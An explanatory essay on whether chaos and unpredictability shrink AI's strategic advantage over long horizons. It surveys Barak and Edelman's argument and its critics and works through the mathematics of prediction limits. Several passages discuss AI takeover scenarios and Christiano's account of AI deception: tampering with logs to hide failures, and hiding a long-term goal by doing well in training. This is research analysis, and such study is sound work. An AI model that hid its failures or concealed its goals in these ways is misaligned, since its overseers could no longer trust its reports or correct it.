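# Chaos, unpredictability and whether AI's advantage shrinks over long timescales

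## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Chess programs beat the best human players largely by looking ahead. Stockfish, one of the strongest, plays better than any person even on an old computer, and on the fastest machines it can examine more than 500 million positions a second. It tries a move, works through the possible replies and its answers to them, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off against good play. Nobody can run a company for twenty years this way, because the directors would have to foresee inventions, wars, new laws, changes of taste and the decisions of rivals that don't exist yet. Some executives do little long-term planning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's Unusual Nvidia Management Style Doesn't Include Long-Term Plans or Reports*, Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, has no five-year or one-year plan and revises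 the company's course continuously.

Artificial intelligence (AI) could be far better than people at chess, programming and mathematics and still have only a slight advantage in steering a company or a country over decades. Some researchers expect this, including Barak and Edelman (2022) in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, because they think the world is too unpredictable for anyone, however intelligent, to predict far ahead. Their critics doubt that long-run success requires predicting far ahead.

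### Terms

The **horizon** of a forecast is how far ahead it reaches. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella this afternoon needs a forecast with a horizon of hours, and a couple planning a garden wedding for next June would like one of many months. The horizon of an action is the time that passes before anyone can judge how it turned out, which may be minutes for a cook salting soup and fifteen years for parents who choose a house for its schools. A decision may pay off in the distant future without depending on any forecast of distant events, and much of the dispute is about how often that happens.

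A **baseline forecast** is a simple rule for judging more sophisticated forecasts. For the wedding, the baseline is the town's average June weather; for a corner shop's takings tomorrow, it might be "the same as today". A forecaster shows skill only by beating the baseline, which can be hard. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that large simulations of the atmosphere are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the place's historical climate record. The **predictability limit** is the horizon beyond which a detailed forecast does no better than the baseline.

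The **skill ceiling** of a task is the best performance that any agent, however intelligent, could reach. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child already plays at the ceiling, because good play on both sides always ends in a draw. When calling fair coin tosses, the ceiling is to be right half the time, and intelligence doesn't help. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which a superintelligence might have little room to improve on people. The task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. By superintelligence they mean a mind with as much thinking power as one likes, but subject to the laws of physics. Those who doubt AI's long-range advantage think that the results of strategy over decades depend a good deal on things nobody can predict, as with a coin toss.

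An agent acts **open-loop** when it fixes a plan in advance and carries it out whatever happens. A boiler on a timer does this if it burns from six to eight every morning, even in a heat wave. An agent acts **closed-loop** when it corrects each action using what it has just observed, as a thermostat does when it measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off. A thermostat can keep a house at twenty degrees all winter without a weather forecast. The chess engine Stockfish also acts closed-loop, because it runs a new search after each of its opponent's moves.

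The last term is **chaos**. A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical states soon become very different. Because no one can measure the starting state perfectly, no one can forecast the system's distant future in detail, although its long-run averages may remain predictable.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the case against a large long-range advantage for AI takes a short form:

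1. Uncertainty grows with the horizon.
2. Beyond some horizon, the best forecast anyone can make is a simple baseline.
3. Success over the long run depends on forecasts over the long run.
4. Extra intelligence therefore adds little over long horizons, and people with AI tools can hold their own against an AI that makes its own long-range plans.

Hardly anyone disputes that uncertainty tends to grow over time, but how fast it grows depends on what is being predicted. Astronomers can give the time of sunrise on a date a century away, but nobody can reliably predict the score of next week's football match. The first step of the argument doesn't require proof that companies or countries are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Heninger and Johnson concede that most of the systems people care about are messier than the textbook examples, which makes it harder to prove that they are unpredictable.

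The second step doesn't specify how long the predictability limit is. Limits of two weeks and ten years would both satisfy it, but they have very different consequences for an AI pursuing a five-year strategy. The step also concerns the best forecast that *anyone* could make, so the failures of today's forecasters support it only indirectly, because these forecasters may have reached the limit or may just not be very good yet.

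Steps 1 and 2 are about predicting and step 4 is about winning, so the argument depends on step 3 to connect them. The thermostat example shows that step 3 cannot hold for every task. It is much less obvious whether it holds for running a firm or for a contest between an AI and a government.

The conclusion makes two claims, and either could be wrong without the other. The first, that extra intelligence adds little over a long horizon, could be false even if nobody can forecast more than a year ahead. One side could still react faster within the year, or end each year with more money and allies than it started with, and extra intelligence would then add a lot over a long horizon without any long forecast. The second, that people with AI tools can hold their own, is true only if they have the tools, the tools are nearly as good as the opponent at short-range work, and the tools do what their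 users want.

### Why it matters

The argument bears on what researchers call the **loss-of-control scenario**, the possibility that AI systems with aims of their own come to outcompete humanity. Many versions of it assume an AI that can outplan people over years. In his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "strategizing" among the powers such an AI might acquire. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover plan might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Such a plan has to keep working for years while other people react to it in ways its planner did not expect. If no intelligence can predict so many reactions, the plan looks much less threatening, and people have more chances to notice it and respond.

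Some scenarios avoid this objection because they are fast. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) that both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the risks of AI, have described an AI that rapidly gains a dominant position. A takeover that lasted a few weeks would need forecasts only a few weeks long, so chaos over the next decade would not prevent it. The four steps therefore apply most strongly to slow scenarios, in which an AI must manoeuvre for years among wary people.

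### From Laplace to Sotala

The opposite idea, that enough intelligence could predict the whole future, is two centuries old. *Essay on probabilities*, which the French mathematician Laplace developed from a 1795 lecture and published in 1814, imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and can do the calculations. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as it sees the past. Laplace thought that the human mind gives a feeble idea of this intelligence in astronomy and moves closer to it with each discovery, but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Still, in this picture more intelligence always gives more foresight, and probability is partly a measure of what the forecaster does not know.

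Laplace could point to an impressive forecast, made decades ahead with pen and paper. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the one astronomers saw in 1531 and 1607, and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the start of April 1759, and was right to within weeks. Laplace went on from the comet to the air, writing that a single molecule of air or vapour follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between the two lies in our ignorance.

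A small error in the position of a comet stays small for a long time, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in its measured state soon grows large. Heninger and Johnson leave aside whether the world is deterministic and argue that it makes little practical difference. Even if exact knowledge of the present would yield exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of the present does not yield approximate knowledge of a chaotic future. Our knowledge is always approximate, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty that no better instrument can remove. An intelligence with unlimited computing power would therefore still lack the exact data that Laplace's imaginary one had. Heninger and Johnson allow that it might be better than people at finding patterns and averages in the chaos, but it could not predict a chaotic future in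 detail.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence applied this line of thought to Bostrom's book in a long review, *machine learning futures 6* (2016). Bostrom worries about what AI will do over thirty years and more. Lawrence answers that anyone who has tested how a forecast responds to small changes in its inputs knows how fast the uncertainty grows, until far enough ahead things become "too misty to compute any more". He argues that more computing power does not help at that distance, because forecasters have to work with simplified models, and closing the gap between model and world takes exponentially more computation. He compares the book's superintelligences to perpetual motion machines, which inventors put great effort into building before physicists worked out the limits on what an engine can do.

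The review also says that Lawrence expects the real contest to be "augmented human vs computer", which is an early version of the second half of step 4. But Lawrence agrees with Bostrom that intelligence probably saturates far above the human level. This is a large concession, because it leaves plenty of room for an AI to be better than people. Whether it leaves room at a thirty-year horizon depends on the number that step 2 doesn't specify.

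Sotala's paper addresses the argument, which it credits to Lawrence and to a 2010 article by Anderson, that extra intelligence brings only limited benefit past a certain point, because an unpredictable environment forces a planner to spend exponentially more resources on evaluating an ever larger number of possibilities. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but points out that this doesn't show humans are close to them. Sotala admits that nobody knows whether the returns to extra intelligence drop off sharply near the human level, but sees no obvious reason why they should. Factors such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brain tissue uses constrain the size of human brains, and it would be a strange coincidence if those constraints had stopped evolution at the very level where more intelligence stops being useful.

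The paper's evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. The best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. They had limited time for each question and probably did not weigh vastly more factors than the rest, so tripling the horizon did not take an exponential increase in effort, at least over that range. The weakness of this evidence is that the range stops short of a year. According to a footnote in the same paper, accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. That footnote supports step 2 on the horizons that matter most for the loss-of-control scenario.

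Sotala's other reply does not depend on long forecasts. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Sotala notes that an activity can be very uncertain and still reward skill. Their examples are poker and warfare, where good moves reliably improve the chances of winning even though the better player often loses. Surprises also become easier to deal with once they have happened. The superforecasters showed no ability to foresee events like the attacks of September 11, 2001, but by Sotala's account similar forecasters could judge what would follow, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban did not hand over Osama bin Laden. An agent acts closed-loop when it watches events and makes a new short-range forecast from each new position. Sotala concludes that no AI could devise a single "superplan" for conquering the world, but that it might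 not need one. In most games, experts cannot work out a winning strategy before the first move either, and they beat novices by adapting better during play.

The novices in that comparison play without help, and Sotala says little about opponents who have it. Near the end of the paper, Sotala remarks that many narrower AI systems will exist by the time anyone can build a general AI, and that people could use some of them to detect and respond to it. Sotala calls this an important question but says it is beyond the paper's scope.

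## Barak and Edelman's argument that AI's edge fades over long horizons

Sotala left open how an AI would fare against people who have AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, centre their November 2022 essay on that contest. They concede much to people who worry about AI, assuming that someone will build a system far better than today's people across many fields and expecting AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They doubt only that such a system would be much better at setting strategy for the years ahead, and they consider this doubt more likely right than wrong.

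### Short-term and long-term AI

An engineer can use standard methods to calculate what load a bridge will bear before it is built, and a programmer can test new software the same afternoon it is written. A prime minister has no comparable way to check an industrial policy, which takes years to work or fail, and people may still disagree about which it did. The essay mentions Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a chief executive whose success is hard to tell from failure even in hindsight.

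Barak and Edelman divide AI along the same line. Short-term AI does work that people can judge soon after it is finished, and long-term AI pursues strategies over years. Short-term AI can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares. Choosing shares today to earn the most by next week is a short-term task, while planning how to maximise a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term one. They count a goal as long-term when it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, measured by time, complexity and the number of people and other agents involved. They define an agent as having a goal if the simplest explanation of everything it did is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Chess experts often judge an engine this way, since moves that puzzled them during the game make sense by the end.

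For people to lose control to AI, according to the essay, two hypotheses must both be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

The essay's main argument targets hypothesis 2. A hostile AI would have to defeat the people of its time, who would have short-term AI to write software, find security holes and monitor other AIs. A country can refuse to build long-term AI and lose little if short-term AI is about as useful, but if short-term AI is far less useful, the country falls behind and competition pushes everyone towards the more dangerous systems.

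Hypothesis 2 may be stronger than the danger requires, because the essay uses "powerful" to mean that long-term AIs would completely dominate short-term ones. Companies often switch to slightly better tools, so a long-term AI that brought in only a few per cent more profit might spread widely even if short-term AI remained perfectly usable.

The essay also considers the abilities that Bostrom thinks could make an AI dangerous. Barak and Edelman readily believe that AI will excel at hacking, technological research and economic productivity, but these are the work of engineers and scientists, and AI could do them well without ending up in charge. An AI might also improve other AIs, but they suspect that this would depend largely on acquiring more hardware. They are sceptical about manipulating people, and remark that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little a large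 advantage in intelligence can help, although a person who offers the dog steak will still do better than another dog would. The last ability is strategy, where they think the world's unpredictability most limits what intelligence can achieve.

### Why the advantage should shrink

Claim 1 of the essay is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Barak and Edelman illustrate it with a sketch of a curve that shows, for each horizon, the ability needed to forecast about as well as anyone could.

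The ability needed to make the best available forecast is low over short horizons, rises over medium ones, and drops again once the predictability limit is reached. A café owner can forecast tomorrow's takings fairly accurately by looking at the same day last week. Forecasting next spring's takings is harder because rents, coffee prices and the new bakery across the road all matter, and someone with good data and strong numerical skills will do noticeably better. In fifteen years the street may have a tram line or no shops at all, so the best available forecast is something like the share of cafés that last fifteen years, which anyone can look up.

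A little algebra gives the core of the claim. Let B(h) be the accuracy of the baseline forecast at horizon h, and M(h) the best accuracy that any agent could reach. A sensible forecaster never does worse than the baseline, and nobody does better than the best possible, so

lead of one forecaster over another ≤ M(h) − B(h).

At the predictability limit, M(h) equals B(h), so the largest possible lead is zero, even for a superintelligent forecaster. This doesn't establish where the limit lies or how valuable a small lead is. For example, a trader whose price forecasts are right 52 per cent of the time has only a tiny lead over a coin toss but can become rich by trading often.

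Barak and Edelman cite weather and economic forecasts, where elaborate models beat simple ones by a wide margin at first and then lose their lead. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the superforecasters that Sotala used as evidence. Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions between two extremes, those that a rule of thumb can answer and those where even sophisticated statistics cannot beat random guessing.

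### Hard to do well, and little to gain

The sketched curve has a weak point on its right-hand side, where the ability needed falls back to a low level. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts as a companion to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, proposes a correction. When detailed forecasts fail, the best remaining method is a rule of thumb, and finding a good one and learning to use it can be very difficult. The skill needed to reach the best possible performance therefore need not fall, although the marginal benefit of intelligence (the improvement that a bit more of it brings) does.

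In the café example, even a forecast based on the share of cafés that last fifteen years takes some skill, because the forecaster must choose which cafés to count: all those in the country, those in towns of similar size, or those whose owners also own the building. A brilliant forecaster would choose better than an ordinary one and be slightly more accurate as a result. With invented numbers, the brilliant forecaster might be right 97 per cent of the time about tomorrow against 95 for the ordinary one, 75 against 60 about next spring, and 54 against 52 about the distant future. The lead is largest in the middle because both forecasters do well about tomorrow and neither can do well about the distant future.

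On the original curve, people forecasting far ahead are already about as good as anyone could be, so an AI couldn't improve on them. On the corrected curve, they may be well short of the best possible, and an AI could regularly beat them by a small amount. AI Impacts concludes that the argument gives a reason to expect a smaller difference in skill than one might have thought, but doesn't show that the difference is close to zero. It thinks people aided by narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. It also says the horizon should take account of how chaotic or complex the system is, since ten years is a short time for a planet's orbit but a very long time for a fashion label.

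Barak defended the original curve in the online discussion that followed the essay. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, had objected that wealth and technology keep growing instead of settling into a fixed pattern. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may well include a trend such as growth, and a fairly simple rule captures it about as well as anything can. The chaotic part is just noise over the long run. Noise hurts complicated rules more than simple ones, so in the long run most of the predictive power comes from the simple rule. Barak pointed to theorems of this kind in the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics that studies rules for turning a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer.

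An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 21 independent signs, each as likely to be yes as no, bear on whether a market will grow, and that an analyst misreads each sign with a probability of 10 per cent. A simple rule goes with the majority of the signs. The misreadings change its answer about one time in five. A complicated rule predicts growth if the number of yeses is odd, so that the meaning of every sign depends on all the others. The misreadings change this rule's answer with probability

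(1 − 0.8²¹) / 2 ≈ 0.495,

where 0.8 is 1 minus twice the error rate. The analyst who uses the complicated rule might as well toss a coin, even if the rule itself is perfectly correct.

This is a good reason to distrust complicated long-range forecasts, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence stops helping, because a rule that is simple to apply can still be very hard to find. Barak and Edelman observe that physicists took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics and can now teach it to undergraduates. If an AI were the first to find the simple rule that best predicts, say, which industries will grow, it would have an advantage until other people discovered or copied the rule.

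### Two firms

The essay's main thought experiment is a competition between two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The other is run and staffed entirely by AI.

In the human-led firm, the advisers simulate the effects of decisions and make suggestions, and the chief executive decides. An adviser has to explain how its suggestion will improve something that people can measure. It might propose selling a product at a loss for a year to gain market share, and the directors could then track that share to see whether the plan was working.

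The AI chief executive in the other firm picks a long-term strategy whose individual steps need not improve anything measurable. Barak and Edelman compare it to a chess engine that sacrifices its queen. The sacrifice may be the best move, but the only explanation might be a tree of replies and counter-replies too large for any person to read. The firm would benefit only by following the strategy to the end, so the directors would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman call this style of strategy "three-dimensional chess" and find little or no evidence that it works in the real world.

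If a strategy depends on twenty independent predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). A chess engine avoids this problem because the rules of chess determine exactly which replies are possible, whereas no such rules limit what customers, competitors and regulators might do.

Barak and Edelman also consider whether an AI might lead a firm well by having a superhuman version of a great executive's gut feeling. They can't rule this out, but they saw nothing in the deep learning of 2022 to support it. They add that such feelings are often about which measure matters most, as when an executive puts users' experience ahead of this year's profit. Once a leader has chosen the measure, other people can check progress against it.

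The comparison leaves out a third firm, whose AI chief executive avoids grand strategies and makes decisions that improve measurable things, as the human one does. Such an AI would not need long forecasts. Barak came close to describing it in the discussion, where he predicted that an AI working independently for long periods would be made of pieces that each make visible progress in the short term. A self-driving car would cross the United States by driving from one point to the next, and its makers wouldn't train it by rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Barak also suggested a stricter definition, under which a strategy is purely long-term only if no combination of short-term measures can explain its value. Claim 1 is quite plausible under that definition, but it covers fewer of the ways an AI might gain power.

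The third firm might also beat the human-led one simply because an AI can take in more information. A critic in the same discussion estimated that the head of Amazon could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, and only after other employees had condensed the company's data and discarded most of it. An AI could take in millions of times as much and notice, for instance, that two distant departments were solving the same problem. If the human chief executive gave this job to AI advisers and accepted all their proposals, the human would be in charge in name only. The essay's reply would be that an adviser's proposals have to make sense to the person who approves them. This requirement protects the firm as long as that person can tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

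### The Swedish conscripts

Is there any evidence that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons? Barak and Edelman offer figures that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which gave a cognitive score to young men who later entered many different occupations. The scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean.)

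| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
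| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors, whose decisions mostly concern the next days or months, score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, roughly three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders' actual scores are far lower. Barak and Edelman also consider whether companies are wrong not to hire cleverer bosses, but find this hard to believe given how much companies already pay.

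Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, called this the weakest point of the essay. He argued that good chief executives are quite clever even if they are not the cleverest people alive, that a single test measures only some kinds of cognitive ability, that experience matters a great deal, and that the people who get the job are not always those who would do it best. Edelman replied that it might be the weakest point, and that good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find.

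A calculation shows how little the averages prove. Suppose that companies choose leaders by a composite score, which mixes cognitive ability with charm, ambition, experience, family connections and luck, and that the top 0.1 per cent get the jobs. If the composite follows a bell curve, the people chosen lie on average 3.37 standard deviations above its mean. Let r be the correlation between cognitive ability and the composite, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If the two follow a joint bell curve, then

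average ability of the leaders = r × 3.37.

For the heads of large firms, this average is 0.85 standard deviations, so r is about 0.25. Barak and Edelman would have expected three standard deviations, which would require an r of about 0.9 and mean that almost nothing but ability mattered.

In this example, even a correlation of 0.25 makes a big difference to a person's chances of becoming a leader. Someone three standard deviations above the mean in ability has about a 0.8 per cent chance of being among the leaders, roughly eleven times the chance of someone with average ability. The leaders' average ability is still modest, because most of the jobs go to the far more numerous people who are fairly clever and strong in other ways. AI Impacts similarly argues, without giving numbers, that having to trade intelligence against a quality such as charisma when choosing leaders would also explain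 the Swedish figures.

Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, which track cognitive scores closely, while becoming a chief executive requires no exam, so the table's comparison of the two professions partly reflects how people enter them. Among the chief executives in the table, ability rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85 standard deviations. The head of a large firm presumably plans further ahead and deals with more people than the head of a small one, so if ability mattered less over long horizons, we might expect it to fall with firm size instead. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a later paper based on the same Swedish records, also finds that chief executives' cognitive ability rises with their firms' assets and with their own pay, though the effect is not very large.

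Researchers have also studied how much the person at the top matters. Critics of the essay pointed to findings in economics that some chief executives do consistently better than others on many measures of a firm's performance. Barak doubted that the skill transfers well, noting that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed with the computer company NeXT. Even if some leaders are reliably better, we still wouldn't know how much of the difference is due to intelligence.

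The more basic difficulty is that the table includes only humans. If the relation in the example stayed linear, a candidate who was average in everything else would need an ability about twelve standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 0.1 per cent on the composite. This is weak support for the essay, because no human has ever been that far above the mean and nobody knows whether the relation is still linear at that distance. An AI also wouldn't have to be average in everything else, since it might have superhuman patience, persuasiveness and experience too.

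Barak and Edelman argue against expecting surprises from intelligence far above the human level. Computer scientists have found that very simple machines can compute only certain things, but that a machine past a fairly low threshold can, given enough memory and time, compute anything any other computer can. Barak and Edelman think people passed a similar threshold long ago. Since then, what humanity can do has depended more on its combined resources, such as books, institutions and now computers, than on how clever each person is. They suggest that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. In the discussion, Barak accepted that something new might still happen at an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for it.

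The analogy is limited because the theorem concerns what a machine can compute eventually, however long it takes. A pocket calculator with unlimited memory could in principle do the work of a supercomputer, but it would take much longer than a human lifetime.

### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

The essay's five other claims are about how developers build AI, and are meant to show that useful AIs needn't have long-term goals. Developers may be able to extract short-term parts from a long-term system and use those instead. A system that rewrites its own code may soon reach the limits of its hardware. Because the training signal fades over long horizons, developers will build many powerful systems by rewarding short pieces of work. A system trained this way should acquire a long-term goal only if that goal helps with the short pieces. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer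 that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low mark for it, and get high marks on later work. They expect that it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total.

Christiano thought that long-term goals could arise anyway, in two ways. In the first, developers judge an AI's code by running it and watching the results for an hour or so, because this works better than reading it. This rewards code that works, but also code that hides its failures, for instance by tampering with the logs. If the developers discover some tampering weeks later and train the AI not to repeat it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will *ever* notice. It would then care about what people find out weeks or months later, which is a long-term goal that nobody meant to give it.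 In the second, an AI happens to pick up a long-term goal during training. It then has a reason to do its short tasks well so that training doesn't change the goal, and developers can't tell from its good marks that it has one. Christiano guessed that the first problem had about a 40 per cent chance of becoming significant if developers kept to the methods of the time, and that the second had about a 25 per cent chance of becoming serious soon and resisting simple fixes.

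Edelman replied that hypothesis 2 requires such deception to occur almost every time, not just often. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much better than constant deception, but said people might be unable to tell deceptive systems from honest ones.

This dispute is about what goals AIs will have, and it doesn't challenge Claim 1. Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and he also doubted that an AI would outwit humanity with brilliant long-range schemes. He still put the overall risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. Neither of his stories requires an AI that plans better than people over years. An AI with ordinary long-range judgement could still be dangerous if it had superhuman skill at short tasks and a goal that conflicts with ours.

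### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, arrived at a similar idea from economics in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about the returns to labour or land. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Similarly, an AI with plenty of intelligence may gain little from more of it when it is short of something else, such as experimental data, time for cells to grow in a dish, or people's permission.

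Amodei's list of limits includes intrinsic complexity. Some things are chaotic, and even the most powerful AI could predict them only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. His example is three bodies, such as stars, moving under one another's gravity. He adds in a footnote that an enormous increase in computing power extends such a forecast only slightly, and that measurement errors may reduce even that gain. In another footnote, he suspects that the economy is a bit like a chaotic system and that people have to manage it mostly in a decentralised way. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough data in one place to understand their customers better than any decentralised process could.

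So far this agrees with Claim 1. But Amodei thinks intelligence achieves more over a decade than over a month, which seems to contradict Barak and Edelman. Many limits that are rigid in the short run loosen later because an intelligent agent finds ways around them. For example, biologists who must wait months for an animal experiment may devise a way to do it in a dish, and physicists who lack data can build a bigger particle accelerator.

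The two views are compatible if we distinguish predicting the distant future from having a long time in which to act. A fruit grower can't predict next year's hailstorms, even by thinking harder, but can use the year to put up nets. Claim 1 is about prediction, while what Amodei describes is more like using the time to prepare.

Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), illustrates how dangerous AI could remain even when chaos limits everyone's forecasts. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. If it chose to, this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". It could also serve a government as a "virtual Bismarck", a strategic adviser named after the Prussian statesman who united Germany. Amodei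 expects powerful AI to make diplomacy and military strategy substantially more effective, a much larger effect than Barak and Edelman would allow.

However, most of the work Amodei gives these geniuses is writing software, breaking into networks, and designing drones and other machines. Barak and Edelman would class nearly all of this as short-term work, and they expect AI to be very good at it. Amodei thinks people could defend themselves only with comparably powerful AI, because without it they would be constantly outsmarted, like mice in a war with humans. Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on people having such AI and on it doing what they ask.

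## How chaos limits prediction

Barak and Edelman assume that forecasts fail beyond some horizon. For a chaotic system, a short calculation shows where this horizon lies and how far a better forecaster could extend it.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error e₀. After a time t, the error has grown to about

error(t) = e₀ · exp(λt),

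where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. If λ is 0.69 per day, errors double every day. The forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest one the user can tolerate, so setting error(t) equal to this tolerance and solving for t gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / e₀).

The length of a reliable forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement adds little time. If errors double daily, a forecast with a starting error of a thousandth of the tolerance lasts about ten days. A twenty-day forecast needs a starting error of a millionth of the tolerance, and a thirty-day forecast needs a billionth. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. A faster computer can't change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the system.

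The formula has a restricted range. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, define the exponent by taking two copies of a system that start closer and closer together, following them for longer and longer, and averaging the rate at which they separate:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(e₀→0) (1/t) · ln(error(t) / e₀).

The formula therefore applies only while the error is small. The error then grows more slowly, and stops growing once the forecast is no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen state of the system.

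A chaotic system's prediction horizon can be long or short by human standards. AI Impacts suggests that the churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that small errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). It estimates that the same growth takes less than a second in chaotic networks of neurons.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) works through an example based on pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has radius R = 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 centimetres wide. A ball bounces among them without losing speed, and the player wants to predict where it will go. A real pinball machine, with its slope and powered bumpers, is harder to predict.

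Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflection by two, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

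(2L/R) · d = (2 × 5 / 2) · d = 5d.

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If we measure time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the horizon is ln(tolerance/e₀) / ln 5. In the table, the tolerance is the radius of a disk, because a ball aimed at the centre could miss the disk if the error were larger.

| Starting error | As a share of the tolerance | Bounces before the forecast fails |
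|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre (a careful human eye) | 1/20 | 1.9 |
| 20 micrometres | 1/1,000 | 4.3 |
| 20 nanometres | 1/1,000,000 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (the width of an atom) | 1/200,000,000 | 11.9 |

A thousandfold improvement in measurement, from 20 micrometres to 20 nanometres, extends the prediction by only 4.3 bounces. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the final limit on precision, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than about a dozen bounces.

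One of Heninger's reasons is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum physics that fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, this rule is less strict than the essay suggests. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in principle have a starting error about ten million times smaller than an atom. That would extend the prediction horizon to roughly 22 bounces, only ten more than with an atom-sized error. But the ball and disks are made of moving atoms, and nobody could make their surfaces that smooth, so a dozen bounces is more realistic.

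None of this stops skilled players from getting high scores, because they mostly keep the ball away from the disks.

### When the horizon has a fixed end

If matter weren't made of particles, a pinball forecaster could predict as far ahead as they liked by making the starting error small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same property in a simple model of chaos he published in 1963. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that some systems have a stricter limit, a finite horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

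These systems contain movements of many sizes. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain small eddies. Errors about the eddies grow fastest and soon spoil the forecast of the clouds. Errors about the clouds then spoil the forecast of the storm.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with a weather model that divides the air into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that the model forecasts storms well for seven days, and that its owners buy a computer powerful enough to halve the width of the boxes. If errors grow twice as fast at the newly visible size as at the old one, the purchase adds three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds less than two. Even after infinitely many halvings, the model would reach only

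7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

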